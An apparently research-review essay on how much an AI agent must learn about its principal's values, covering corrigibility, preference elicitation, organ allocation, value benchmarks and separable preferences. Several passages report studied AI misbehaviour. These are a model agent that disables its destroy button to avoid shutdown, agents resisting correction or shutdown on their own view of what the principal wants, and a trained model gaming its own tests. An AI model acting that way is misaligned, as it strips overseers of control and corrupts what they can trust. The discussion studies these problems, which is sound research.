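But the answer depends on how the list divides up her possible goals. Suppose it counts a year in each of twenty countries as a separate goal, and the agent could also buy a non-refundable package that guarantees her a year in any of them. Savings now give her log₂(23 × 0.9²), or about 4.2 bits, and the package gives her log₂ 20, or about 4.3, so the agent favours the package, though nothing about Ana has changed. Whoever draws up the list has already judged which differences matter to people. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the agent needs no data about the individual, but they warn that a badly chosen set of goals could mislead it. They suggest a compromise in which the agent gradually learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. This would solve Ana's problem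 by giving the agent more knowledge about values.

Another result is less reassuring for a plan that depends on people staying in control. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the agent usually lets people pause it but disables the destroy button, because destroying the agent would permanently deprive people of its help.

### Letting the principal change the aims

An agent whose final aims are left open has to let its principal change them. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because it is unlikely to achieve that goal once somebody has given it another. Seth Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, points out that this is true even of an agent that only wants to carry out its latest instruction. If it has been told to fetch coffee,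 it has a reason to avoid a new instruction that would stop it. Herd would make the agent care more about following the next instruction, but that gives it a reason to avoid being shut down before the instruction comes. So he adds an order to shut down when told, ranked above everything else, and admits that the result feels like "a clumsy hack".

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a more systematic way to make nearly any goal corrigible. The agent chooses each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by preventing them. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further and proposes that the agent's only aim should be to help its principal correct it. There is little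 evidence about how well that would work. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed from the idea.

Corrigibility substitutes for some knowledge of values, since Ana can correct her agent's misunderstandings about her. But she has to notice them first, and until then the agent needs some other basis for acting. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent could accept every correction and still not benefit its principal.

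### What "short-term" means

In the comments on Christiano's post about strategy-stealing, Wei Dai objected that an agent cannot both respect people's short-term preferences and do well for them in the long run. People plan badly, so an agent that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that understands their real goals and plans for those directly. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is gaining better positions, but all you can do about it is let your own AI choose every move and play to win.

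The chess example is a good argument against insisting on your own plans. It is a weaker argument that the agent needs to know your long-run values, because a chess program needs no information about you beyond your wish to win. The question is whether flexible influence can serve as a goal in life the way winning does in chess.

Wei Dai also suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. In Christiano's earlier writing, the term covered modest preferences, like making an appointment for Tuesday, and an agent that served them seemed safe because it did nothing surprising. Now the term also covered a preference to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and serving that preference made the agent competitive with its rivals.

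Christiano replied that he intended his narrow learners as a step in training, and that the AI people finally used would be more capable. He used "preferences" to mean preferences on reflection, roughly what someone would want after thinking it through under ideal conditions, not what she says when asked. A user may not be able to tell whether she is still in control, so an agent that satisfied only her present opinion about this would not give her what she wants.

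Another commenter, riceissa, tried to clear up the confusion by listing six ways in which preferences can be "short" or "long".

| What varies | Short | Long | Does it concern horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Preferences about the near future | Preferences about the far future | Yes |
| Basis of choice | Judging the next action | Steering the future towards a goal | Partly: it settles who does the long-term planning |
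| Reflection | What the person wants now | What she would want after much thought | No |
| Search | A limited search for plans | A search that finds less obvious consequences | No: this is skill |
| Description | The agent aims at "whatever she wants" | It aims at the particular things she wants | No |
| Understanding | She can follow the reasons herself | She can check them only with help from AI | No |

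Christiano answered that "short" described only the time span and the basis of choice, and that he still meant the preferences people would have after long reflection. Another commenter, abramdemski, objected that an agent serving short-term preferences would then feed people sweets, since on reflection they like the taste and avoid sweets only for the sake of their later health. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about what happens soon, which people base largely on the later consequences.

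This answers the objection about sweets, but the preferences are then hardly short-term. To judge an action as Ana would on reflection, an agent has to predict how she would weigh its effects on her life at seventy. Her long-run values are no longer the agent's goal, but it still needs at least an estimate of them to predict her judgement. The method reduces what the agent must know about her values only where her judgement is easier to predict than the values behind it, which may be quite common. For example, an agent that doesn't know what Ana would spend her savings on can still be fairly sure that she wouldn't want them locked up for forty years.

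Relying on what Ana would want on reflection can also weaken her control over the agent. As Wei Dai noted, an agent might resist Ana's attempt to shut it down because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people may want to enforce corrigibility even where it differs from what they would prefer on reflection.

A training method from Google DeepMind avoids predicting anyone's reflection by having an overseer judge each step. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

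r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would replace A with the rewards that actually follow. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

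So an agent can take useful steps towards a distant aim while optimising only the next step, provided somebody else supplies the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer cannot understand, a limitation close to Wei Dai's worry.

### At what cost?

The same dispute has returned over agents that follow instructions. Herd expects developers to rely on instruction-following for their first very capable systems, and hopes people can then use those systems to work out how to build ones that share human values. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that there is no stable intermediate stage. Every instruction is ambiguous, and to follow it as intended an agent must answer questions such as "How much?", "How far?" and "At what cost?" The paper says an agent would eventually do something its principals never meant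 unless it knew everything they value, including what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Herd replied that long-term intentions are mostly incoherent because people don't have many of them, and that he meant only following instructions as people intended them at the time. But his critic thought the same problem would arise in the short term, and it does. How serious it is depends on what the agent may do to carry out the instruction. When Ana's agent chose between three flats, "At what cost?" involved only one trade-off, between rent and travelling time. If she tells it to make her rich by forty and lets it use any legal means, it could sacrifice nearly anything she cares about. The argument therefore seems right about making her rich, but not about choosing a flat.

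### Life along the way

Christiano lists eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail, and concludes that it isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to work with. Many of the failures involve rivals. For example, people may be unable to build AI that serves them at all, or a reckless minority may threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. These matter little to an agent managing one woman's savings. The more relevant failures arise because people want things besides influence over the future.

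People want to stay alive. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips could release a plague, and people's own AI could not do the same without killing the people it serves. People also want to stay sane and in touch with one another. If an agent's aim is whatever its principal wants, someone can redirect it by manipulating the principal. The agent could protect its principal by cutting off their contact with almost everybody, but few people would accept that. People also have many wishes about the present, so they won't use all their resources to gain influence. If AI systems hold 1 per cent of resources and use all of it to gain influence, while people hold the rest and use only a tenth of it that way, the AI systems end up with about 9 per cent of the influence (1 part in 10.9).

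Christiano treats this mainly as a one-time loss in a competition, and thinks most short-term wishes are compatible with gathering resources, though he says he isn't confident. But a single principal such as Ana also has to live through the years in which she gathers resources. An agent that puts off every question about her aims until she is seventy has in effect decided that her thirties are for saving. The money she saves cannot buy back an evening with a child who has since grown up. Even an agent that keeps her options open must therefore know how much she would give up now for more choice later.

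Leaving the aims until later also gives the decision to whoever Ana is by then. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century nobleman who cares about the future. If he thinks that later generations will be wiser and should have what they want, he need only make sure that nothing rash happens in the meantime. If he has very specific wishes, keeping everyone's options open does little for him. Similarly, if Ana wants her money to go to a cause that she fears she may abandon, the agent would serve her better by committing some of it now. It has to know whether she trusts her later self, which is itself a question about her values. (Where a choice is permanent, waiting has a value of its own.)

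The argument holds up well for the €60,000, as long as the agent can only choose between investments. Money is useful for most of what Ana might want at seventy, so the agent needs to know little more than her attitude to risk, when she might need the money, and whether she wants to leave the decision open. The argument does not hold for an agent that runs her whole life over the same forty years, because that agent trades off her present interests against her future ones every day, in friendships, work, health and family as well as money.

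## How does the number of things at issue change what must be known?

An agent that runs Ana's whole life has to know more of her trade-offs than one that only invests her savings. The number it has to know depends on how the things she cares about combine. If she gives each a fixed weight and adds them up, doubling the number of things roughly doubles the number of questions the agent has to ask her. If they can combine in any way, the number of questions can grow so fast that nobody could answer them all.

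### When value is a weighted sum

Suppose the value of an outcome to Ana is

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where x₁ to x_d record how well the outcome does on each of the d things that matter, and the weights w₁ to w_d add up to 1. The agent asks her which of two outcomes she prefers and works out the weights from her answers.

With two things at issue, such as rent and travelling time, the agent has only one weight to find, because the two weights sum to 1. It can ask the principal to choose between two outcomes that would be equally good if the weight were 0.5. The answer shows which side of 0.5 the weight is on, and the next question splits that half in two. After five questions, the weight is known to lie in an interval 1/32 wide. Reaching a width of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) questions, so ten times the precision takes only three or four more questions.

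When d things are at issue, the agent can do the same for each of d − 1 weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives such a method. Small errors in many weights add up, so each weight needs a slightly narrower interval, and the total is on the order of d log(√d/ε) comparisons.

No method can do much better. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves this by counting. There can be on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) possible Anas whose weights are so far apart that no single estimate is within ε of two of them. Each question has three possible answers (one outcome, the other, or neither), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different series of answers. If 3^Q is smaller than the number of these Anas, at least two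 of them must give the same answers. The agent then makes the same estimate for both, and that estimate is more than ε away from the weights of at least one. Q must therefore be at least on the order of d log(1/ε).

In the method that comes close to this limit, the agent chooses its questions. An agent that only watches Ana choose may never find her weights. If one option in every pair is better in all respects, as the Centre flat was better than South, she makes the same choices whatever her weights are. Ge and colleagues show that a watching agent can still learn to predict her choices between pairs like those it has seen, and that the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d. Those predictions may be good enough until the agent's task broadens to include other kinds of choices.

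An agent may also need more answers if it can ask only about things that already exist. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) considers an agent that ranks n items, each a point in d dimensions. For 1,000 items in five dimensions, about 100 answers would in principle contain enough information. But with an unlucky arrangement of the items, the agent may need at least 999.

### When things can combine in any way

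Many preferences are not sums of separate values for each thing. Ana might want a garden only if the street is quiet. Suppose the agent knows nothing about how she combines things except that more of a good thing is never worse.

Say Ana might want ten features in a home and can afford exactly five. She has 252 possible combinations, and none contains another, so knowing that more features are never worse doesn't help the agent compare them. Ana could be happy with any selection of these combinations and unhappy with the rest, which makes 2²⁵² possible value structures. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so in the worst case the agent needs 252 answers, one for each combination.

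If the agent only has to please Ana once, she can name a combination she likes. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a theorem about a task without this shortcut, in which an agent serves two people and must find the outcome with the greatest total value to both. If each person likes some combinations and not others, the agent has to find one that both like. A standard result about communication implies that, whatever questions the agent asks, this takes in the worst case a number of bits proportional to the number of combinations, which grows exponentially with d.

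The table compares the growth rates for ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants, so the figures are not actual question counts and are only meaningful when compared down a column.

| Things that matter (d) | Weighted sum, least possible: d log₂(1/ε) | Weighted sum, Ge and colleagues' method: d log₂(√d/ε) | Any rising function: ways to choose half the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 27 | 10 (choosing two) |
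| 10 | 43 | 60 | 252 |
| 20 | 86 | 130 | 184,756 |

Going from ten things to twenty doubles the least possible number for a weighted sum, but it multiplies the number of combinations by 733.

This worst case is probably far from any real person, since nobody has 184,756 unrelated opinions about homes. A more moderate model keeps the sum and adds a weight for each pair of things that might affect each other, such as the garden and the quiet street. Then 5, 10 and 20 things need at most 15, 55 and 210 weights. The agent needs fewer if Ana's preferences in one area hold regardless of what happens in the others.

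### Who should get a heart

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the weighted sum on the allocation of donated hearts in the United States. They worked with clinical experts to choose six objectives: the years of life gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. The two groups are patients from poor areas and patients who are hard to match because of their antibodies or type O blood.

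Participants saw two sets of results for the whole country and chose the one they preferred, or said it was too close to call. In one example, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A and gained 0.7 more years of life per heart, but it gave transplants to 55 fewer patients from poor areas.

The method has two phases. The computer starts with every possible set of weights and asks up to 30 questions to narrow them down. For each question, it picks two outcomes that would be equally good if the weights were at the centre of the region not yet ruled out, so either answer removes a large part of that region. This works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will take.

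The computer then switches to a grid of millions of possible outcomes, scaled so that a person's favourite outcome has the same proportions as her weights. It discards the outcomes that her earlier answers rule out. Then it asks her to rank a random sample of the rest by comparing pairs, discards whatever the ranking rules out, and repeats this until it finds her favourite. The expected number of questions in this phase has a guaranteed limit, but the limit grows roughly with d² instead of d.

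In simulations with six objectives, the combined method needed about as many questions as Ge and colleagues' method and worked better with noisy answers. Random selection had not reached the target precision after 250 questions.

The 26 people who finished came from academic communities, and over half had doctorates. They needed between 17 and 74 questions to reach a precision of 0.05, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up after an average of about eight questions.

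Each participant who finished then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent excluding answers marked too close to call. Most errors were on near ties. When Zilberstein and colleagues forgave errors where the two options' predicted values differed by at most 0.1, accuracy rose to 91.2 per cent.

They also checked whether a weighted sum was too simple. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in words, and three language models used their answers and explanations to predict the further ten choices. The models got between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent right. With the learned weights as well, they got up to 79.2 per cent right, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weights alone. That last gap, about four answers out of 130, doesn't show that the sum is better than the best language model. But if the explanations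 contained something important that the sum missed, the models failed to use it.

Averaging the participants' weights gave a single measure of value, and a neural network learned an allocation policy to maximise it. The table shows how that policy performed in a simulation based on patient and donor records from April to December 2019. "Life years only" is a rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years from it.

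| | Average weight | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
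| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The score is the policy's value by the participants' average weights, divided by the value of the best allocation anyone could have made knowing every future donor and patient. The current policy scores 0.66 and the optimised one 0.95. But the rule that counts only life years already scores 0.92, without using any of the weights. Most of the improvement came from knowing which objective mattered most, and the exact weights mainly helped the two disadvantaged groups. (The scores also depend on the values of 26 academics, which the current policy was never designed to serve.)

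### Outcomes and single decisions

Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked about single decisions, such as which of two patients should come first, or whether blood type should count for more than distance. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. A respondent might put the sickest patient first because she thinks this saves the most life, but a very sick patient may live only a short time after the transplant. Her answer then mixes a value (saving life) with a mistaken belief about how to do it, and an agent that learns from it copies the mistake.

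Asking about outcomes can also greatly reduce d. The simulation used 120 characteristics of the patient and donor to predict how long a transplant would last. A participant comparing patients might have had to weigh many of these, but participants compared outcomes instead, which differed in only six ways. The 120 characteristics matter for the factual predictions, which the computer can learn to make from medical records.

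Similarly, Ana's agent could ask whether she would spend €10 more a week to save two hours of cooking, instead of asking which pasta she wants. This only works if the outcomes include everything she cares about. People sometimes care about a decision itself, for example because they made someone a promise, and averages over thousands of patients don't show whether anyone kept such a promise.

Few decisions have higher stakes than these, yet about 40 questions per person were enough because only six things were at issue. The stakes may still affect how small ε needs to be. The agent that handles Ana's affairs for one Saturday deals mostly with smaller matters, but these could easily involve twenty things she cares about. If the number of questions grew in proportion, the agent would need to ask about 130 to learn her weights to the same precision. Nearly half of the people who started the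 heart study gave up well before the 40th question.

### Do deeper values carry over?

That estimate treats every weight as separate. But Ana might buy second-hand clothes, take trains and eat little meat all for the same reason. Suppose her life has eight areas with five things at issue in each. Learning 40 separate weights to a precision of 0.05 takes on the order of 173 questions by the formula d log₂(1/ε). If four deeper values determined all 40 weights, and the agent knew how they did so, it would need on the order of 17 questions.

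The agent has to identify the deeper value correctly, though, and a series of choices often fits more than one value. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain things. By chance, they are all family doctors. An agent that noticed only that they were family doctors would steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

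Their test creates such coincidences on purpose. A language model reads between 5 and 40 examples in which a user always prefers an option that combines a deep value with a surface feature. For example, she may choose a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that promotes justice. The test question then swaps the surface features, so the model must predict whether she would choose the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

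The deep values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values, such as tradition and security, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The surface features were twenty preferences that people had rated as shallow. The scenarios came from eight areas, including health care, finance and education.

Nine models, giving about 105,000 answers in total, followed the deep value only 30 per cent of the time. Every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalise the deep value raised the rate to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The rate varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51 per cent for tradition.

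The scenarios seem clear enough, since people who were told which value a user preferred predicted her choice correctly in 91 per cent of cases. Language models also did well when told which values the options represented, so their difficulty seems to be in working out the value from the choices.

But the examples fit both explanations perfectly, so they can't show which is right. This is probably why 40 examples helped no more than 5. The benchmark measures what a model assumes when the evidence supports both explanations equally, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based answer isn't always the reasonable one. The models are also old by now, the newest being from April 2025. An agent that can ask questions could find out which explanation is right by offering the user one choice where the value favors one option and the feature favors the other.

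The agent could also ask its principal for her reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the preferences themselves. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

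Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well this lasts. Their models chose ships for trading runs after training on documents that favoured either a charter of rules or the largest profit. After further training on 8,192 examples that fitted both aims, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter in 90 per cent of test cases. When 164 of those examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that the earlier training is fragile. But those 164 were the only examples that showed which aim the choices served, so it may be reasonable for a model to give them so much weight. Even so, a few slips by Ana could teach her agent the wrong value.

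Another of their experiments is more discouraging. The further examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The models followed those five almost perfectly, but reading about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two only from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another.

Research on personal assistants also suggests that knowledge of a user's preferences in one area carries over only partly to others. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict a user's unstated preference from four options. With no history, the models were right 25.75 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Five preferences from other areas that reflected a mixture of personality traits raised this only to 29.25 per cent, but five that reflected the relevant trait raised it to 63 per cent. The questions were artificial and built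 around personality traits, which probably exaggerates the effect. On an existing question set that was not built around traits, the figures were 46.25, 67.5 and 82.5 per cent, in the same order.

*MemoryCD* (2026) found that information about a person's taste in electronics helped a model predict their taste in home and kitchen goods, where brand and durability also matter. Information about their taste in books helped much less. An agent therefore probably needs some new knowledge for each new area of life, but less when the area resembles one it already knows. In other areas, the person's deeper values give the agent a good first guess, which it should check before relying on it.

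### Does the number depend on the description?

One could object that d is arbitrary. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes Schwartz's theory as having nineteen values, which combine into four broader ones. The AI company Anthropic lists 3,307 values that its Claude models express in use. At a precision of 0.05, d log₂(1/ε) is about 17 questions for four values, 82 for nineteen and over 14,000 for 3,307, and these can't all be the number needed for the same person.

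Dividing something into more items doesn't by itself give an agent more to learn about its principal's values. An agent could split Ana's grocery bill into fifty separate prices, but a euro spent on rice matters as much to her as a euro spent on soap, so the agent knows without asking that all fifty prices should be weighted equally.

How much the agent must know depends on the number of independent ways in which the available options differ. If every extra ten square metres in a flat adds €100 to the rent, space and rent count as one difference, and the agent needs to know only whether Ana thinks the space is worth the money. With n options, there can be at most n − 1 independent differences. Three flats therefore have at most two, even if someone describes them with 3,307 values, and with so few flats the agent could just ask Ana to compare them.

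The description does matter if it is too coarse. The heart study counted all deaths on the waiting list together, so a participant who thought a child's death was worse than an eighty-year-old's had no way to express that. Even exact values for the six weights would misrepresent her. Adding age to the description would raise d to seven, but she already cared about age before it was added.

An agent can't count the differences between options until it has a list of the options, and it won't have that list on the morning of Ana's Saturday.

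## When can one area of life be handed over without knowledge of the others?

Ana could divide her Saturday tasks among several agents, with one for groceries, one for bills and one for invitations, instead of giving them all to one agent. None of them would then need to know all her trade-offs. But this works only if the best choice in each area doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, economists studying how households budget worked out when this condition holds.

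### A budget for each area

Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, started from a familiar habit. People first decide how much to spend on food, clothing and so on, and then spend each sum without thinking about the others. He argued that this makes sense if a person's preferences form a tree with a branch for each area:

U = F(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …, f_m(x_m)).

Here x₁ is everything Ana gets in the first area, f₁ measures how good that is for her within that area, and F combines the m results into a single value. F rises whenever any one of these results rises.

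Economists call preferences of this form weakly separable. Ana's trade-offs between goods within an area do not depend on anything outside that area. If she would give up two loaves for a melon when her rent is €900, she would also make that trade when it is €1,200, provided the rest of her groceries are the same. Her trade-offs between areas can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose her groceries consist of fresh food (a) and staples (b), and f₁ = a^0.6 × b^0.4. She then does best to spend 60 per cent of the grocery budget on fresh food and 40 per cent on staples, whatever their prices. An agent with €500 for the month therefore spends €300 on fresh food and €200 on staples, even if her rent goes up or she takes up the cello. If the rent makes her cut the budget to €400, the agent spends €240 and €160, and it doesn't need to know why the budget changed.

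In 1971 the economist W. M. Gorman proved that this kind of delegation works exactly when preferences are weakly separable. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) set out this theorem alongside related results in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*. The agent needs only its budget, the prices in its own area and that area's function. This is enough because F rises with f₁, so the best use of any food budget is whatever makes f₁ largest, and f₁ depends only on food.

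No weaker condition is enough. If Ana's trade-off between fresh food and staples depends on something else in her life, she may want different baskets in two situations with the same food budget and prices. An agent that knows only the budget and prices will buy the same basket in both, so it will be wrong in at least one.

### Ana takes up running

Now suppose Ana starts training for a marathon. She is hungrier and wants more pasta, rice and bread, so her function becomes a^0.4 × b^0.6. She would now spend €200 on fresh food and €300 on staples. Her agent, which doesn't know about the running, still spends €300 on fresh food and €200 on staples. It has the right budget and the right prices, but its basket is worth only about 92 per cent as much to her as the best one, which is equivalent to losing about €39 of the €500.

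To fix this, the agent needs one more fact (how much Ana is running) and one more piece of knowledge about her values (how running changes what she wants to eat). In effect, its area now covers running as well as food, but it still doesn't have to learn about the rest of her life.

The dependence may also go only one way. An agent can probably plan Ana's training without knowing how she trades melons for bread. Blackorby and colleagues describe such one-way structures using clothes and housing, both of which help keep a person warm. An agent that buys clothes would need to know about the housing, because a jumper is less useful in a warm flat, but the agent that chooses the flat might not need to know about the jumpers.

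### Who sets the budgets?

Whoever decides that groceries get €500 still has to know how Ana trades one area against another. If her life again has eight areas with five things at issue in each, and value is a weighted sum, there are 39 independent trade-offs. Eight agents each need to know the four within their own area, for a total of 32, and whoever sets the budgets needs to know the other seven. No one has to know more than seven, but the total is still 39. Separability reduces that total only relative to preferences in which things from different areas can combine in any way, where the number of questions can grow exponentially.

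Setting the budgets also takes a lot of factual knowledge. A rule for dividing Ana's income among the areas always exists, but whoever applies it may need to know every price. Strotz proposed using a single price index for each area, such as the price of "food" instead of the prices of rice and melons. Gorman showed in 1959 that weak separability is not enough to justify this, and Strotz published a correction in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

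If preferences are weakly separable, price indices are enough in two cases. In one, the person buys the goods within each area in the same proportions however large the budget is. Ana's groceries fit this case, since she wants to spend 60 per cent of any grocery budget on fresh food and the rest on staples. If fresh food rises in price by 10 per cent and staples fall by 10 per cent, whoever sets her budgets only needs to know that food as a whole costs 1.5 per cent more. Real people usually change the proportions they buy when they have more to spend. In a comment published with Blackorby and colleagues' paper, Louis Phlips wrote that "we all know that no branches are homothetic", meaning that no area of spending keeps the same proportions at every budget.

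The other case requires strong separability, where overall value can be written as a sum,

U = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_m(x_m),

along with a further restriction on each f. When there are three or more areas, strong separability means that any combination of areas is independent of the rest. Suppose Ana gives one agent €900 for food and leisure together and deals with housing herself. Under weak separability, the agent can choose among foods and among concerts, but how many concerts she would give up for better food may depend on whether her flat has a decent kitchen. Under strong separability it does not, so the agent can also divide the €900.

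Areas of life share time as well as money. An agent with €500 for groceries and no limit on cooking time could fill Ana's evenings with soaking and boiling dried beans. The agent also needs a budget of hours, or a rule for how much an hour is worth.

### Areas that overlap

Ana's running affects what she wants to eat. It also affects how much she enjoys an evening out, because she trains early the next morning, and the value of evenings out depends in turn on where she lives. But her taste in food may have nothing to do with her flat. A generalised additive model represents such preferences as a sum over small groups, which can overlap:

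u = u₁(food, running) + u₂(running, evenings out) + u₃(evenings out, flat).

This is less restrictive than giving each item a separate value and adding them up, but much simpler than letting every item affect every other. If each of the four items has three possible levels, there are 81 combinations, but three tables of nine numbers can describe them all. An agent that only buys food needs to know u₁ and how much Ana is running.

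Learning u₁ takes more care than using it, because running also appears in u₂, so a question that compares different amounts of running is partly about evenings out. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, solve this by holding the neighbouring items at a standard level. The agent might tell Ana to assume that she goes out once a week and ask her to compare combinations of food and running. They prove that her answer then doesn't depend on any other items, such as the flat, so the agent need not mention them. After these local questions, the agent has to ask at most two questions per group about complete outcomes, to put all the groups on the same scale.

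They tested this on the car-rental problem from their work on worst-case regret. Its 26 features allow about 62 billion configurations, but the features fall into 13 groups of at most five, so 378 numbers were enough to describe a user's preferences. With simulated users and the common scale already known, choosing the most useful local question each time at least halved the error after 50 questions, whereas choosing questions at random reduced it by at most 20 per cent after 100.

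The method needs a list of the groups at the start, and Braziunas and Boutilier consider finding that list a priority for further research. Which things belong together is itself a fact about the principal's values. An agent that has never connected food with running has no reason to ask about them together.

### Linked choices, made one at a time

If areas are linked and each agent decides as though they were not, the agents make a mistake that psychologists and economists have studied in individuals, called narrow bracketing. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

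Most people (73 per cent) took the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Only 3 per cent did the reverse. The popular pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

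The same thing can happen to Ana with two agents that both know her preferences perfectly. One is selling her old bicycle. It can take €85 from a shop or wait for a private buyer, with an even chance of getting €200 or nothing. The other is handling a disputed €200 bill. It can settle for €105 or contest the bill, with an even chance of paying the full €200 or nothing.

Ana dislikes risk when she stands to gain, and would accept as little as €80 instead of the even chance of €200. When she stands to lose, she doesn't mind risk, and would pay no more than €100 to avoid an even chance of losing €200. So the first agent takes the €85 and the second contests the bill. Each does what she would want if its decision were the only one, and she ends up either €85 better off or €115 worse off. If both had done the opposite, she would have ended up either €95 better off or €105 worse off, with the same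 odds.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that such a pair of decisions exists for almost any attitude to risk. The proof requires only that the amount a person would give up to avoid some gamble changes when the same sum is added to every outcome. The exception is constant absolute risk aversion, where that amount stays the same however rich the person is. The two gambles can be independent, as they are here. Ana's bicycle and her bill are connected only because the money goes into and out of the same account, but that is enough to link the decisions.

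Rabin and Weizsäcker also repeated the original experiment in a London laboratory and in a survey of the American public. The table shows how many people chose the worse pair.

| Stakes and setting | Two separate choices | One choice between totals |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £10, paid for real, laboratory | 28% | 0% |
| Up to £10, hypothetical, laboratory | 34% | Not tested |
| Up to £1,000, hypothetical, laboratory | 54% | Not tested |
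| Up to $1,000, hypothetical, US survey | 66% | 6% |

Rabin and Weizsäcker's statistical model implied that about 89 per cent of people bracket narrowly. But narrow bracketing doesn't explain why, in another of their problems, 29 per cent chose the worse pair even when they saw the totals, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. They also didn't measure how often people face such pairs in ordinary life.

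*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) tested the idea more directly, with investments, gifts of money to other people, and shopping for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Between 40 and 43 per cent of participants behaved as narrow bracketing predicts, and at most 15 per cent considered all their choices together. After allowing for how easily behaviour could fit each description, Ellis and Freeman classed 73 per cent of participants as narrow bracketers, 14 per cent as broad and 5 per cent as in between.

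Ana could easily solve this problem by telling both agents to ignore risk when the sums are small and take whichever option is better on average. Both would then gamble, and she would no longer give up €10. For larger sums, she could give one agent all the risky decisions. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, show that people who consider more of their sources of income together are less prone to choosing a combination that is worse than an available alternative, whatever their tastes.

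### Are real preferences separable?

Strotz took the familiarity of household budgeting as evidence that people's preferences form a tree. Purchase data support this less clearly. Phlips wrote in 1975 that tests of strong separability "invariably" led researchers to reject it. Results for weak separability are more mixed. *Tests of Weak Separability in Disaggregated Meat-Products* (Nayga and Capps, 1994) used supermarket scanner data on 21 meat products and rejected weak separability for all four product groupings tested. *Maintaining and Testing Separability in Demand Systems* (Moschini, Moro and Green, 1994) found support in American data for the usual separability assumptions about food and meat.

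Both studies used the same type of demand equations, so the disagreement probably comes from the data or the groupings. It may be easier to separate food from the rest of a household's spending than to separate one kind of meat from another. If so, Ana would do better to have one agent buy all her food than to have one buy the beef and another the pork, though two studies are limited evidence.

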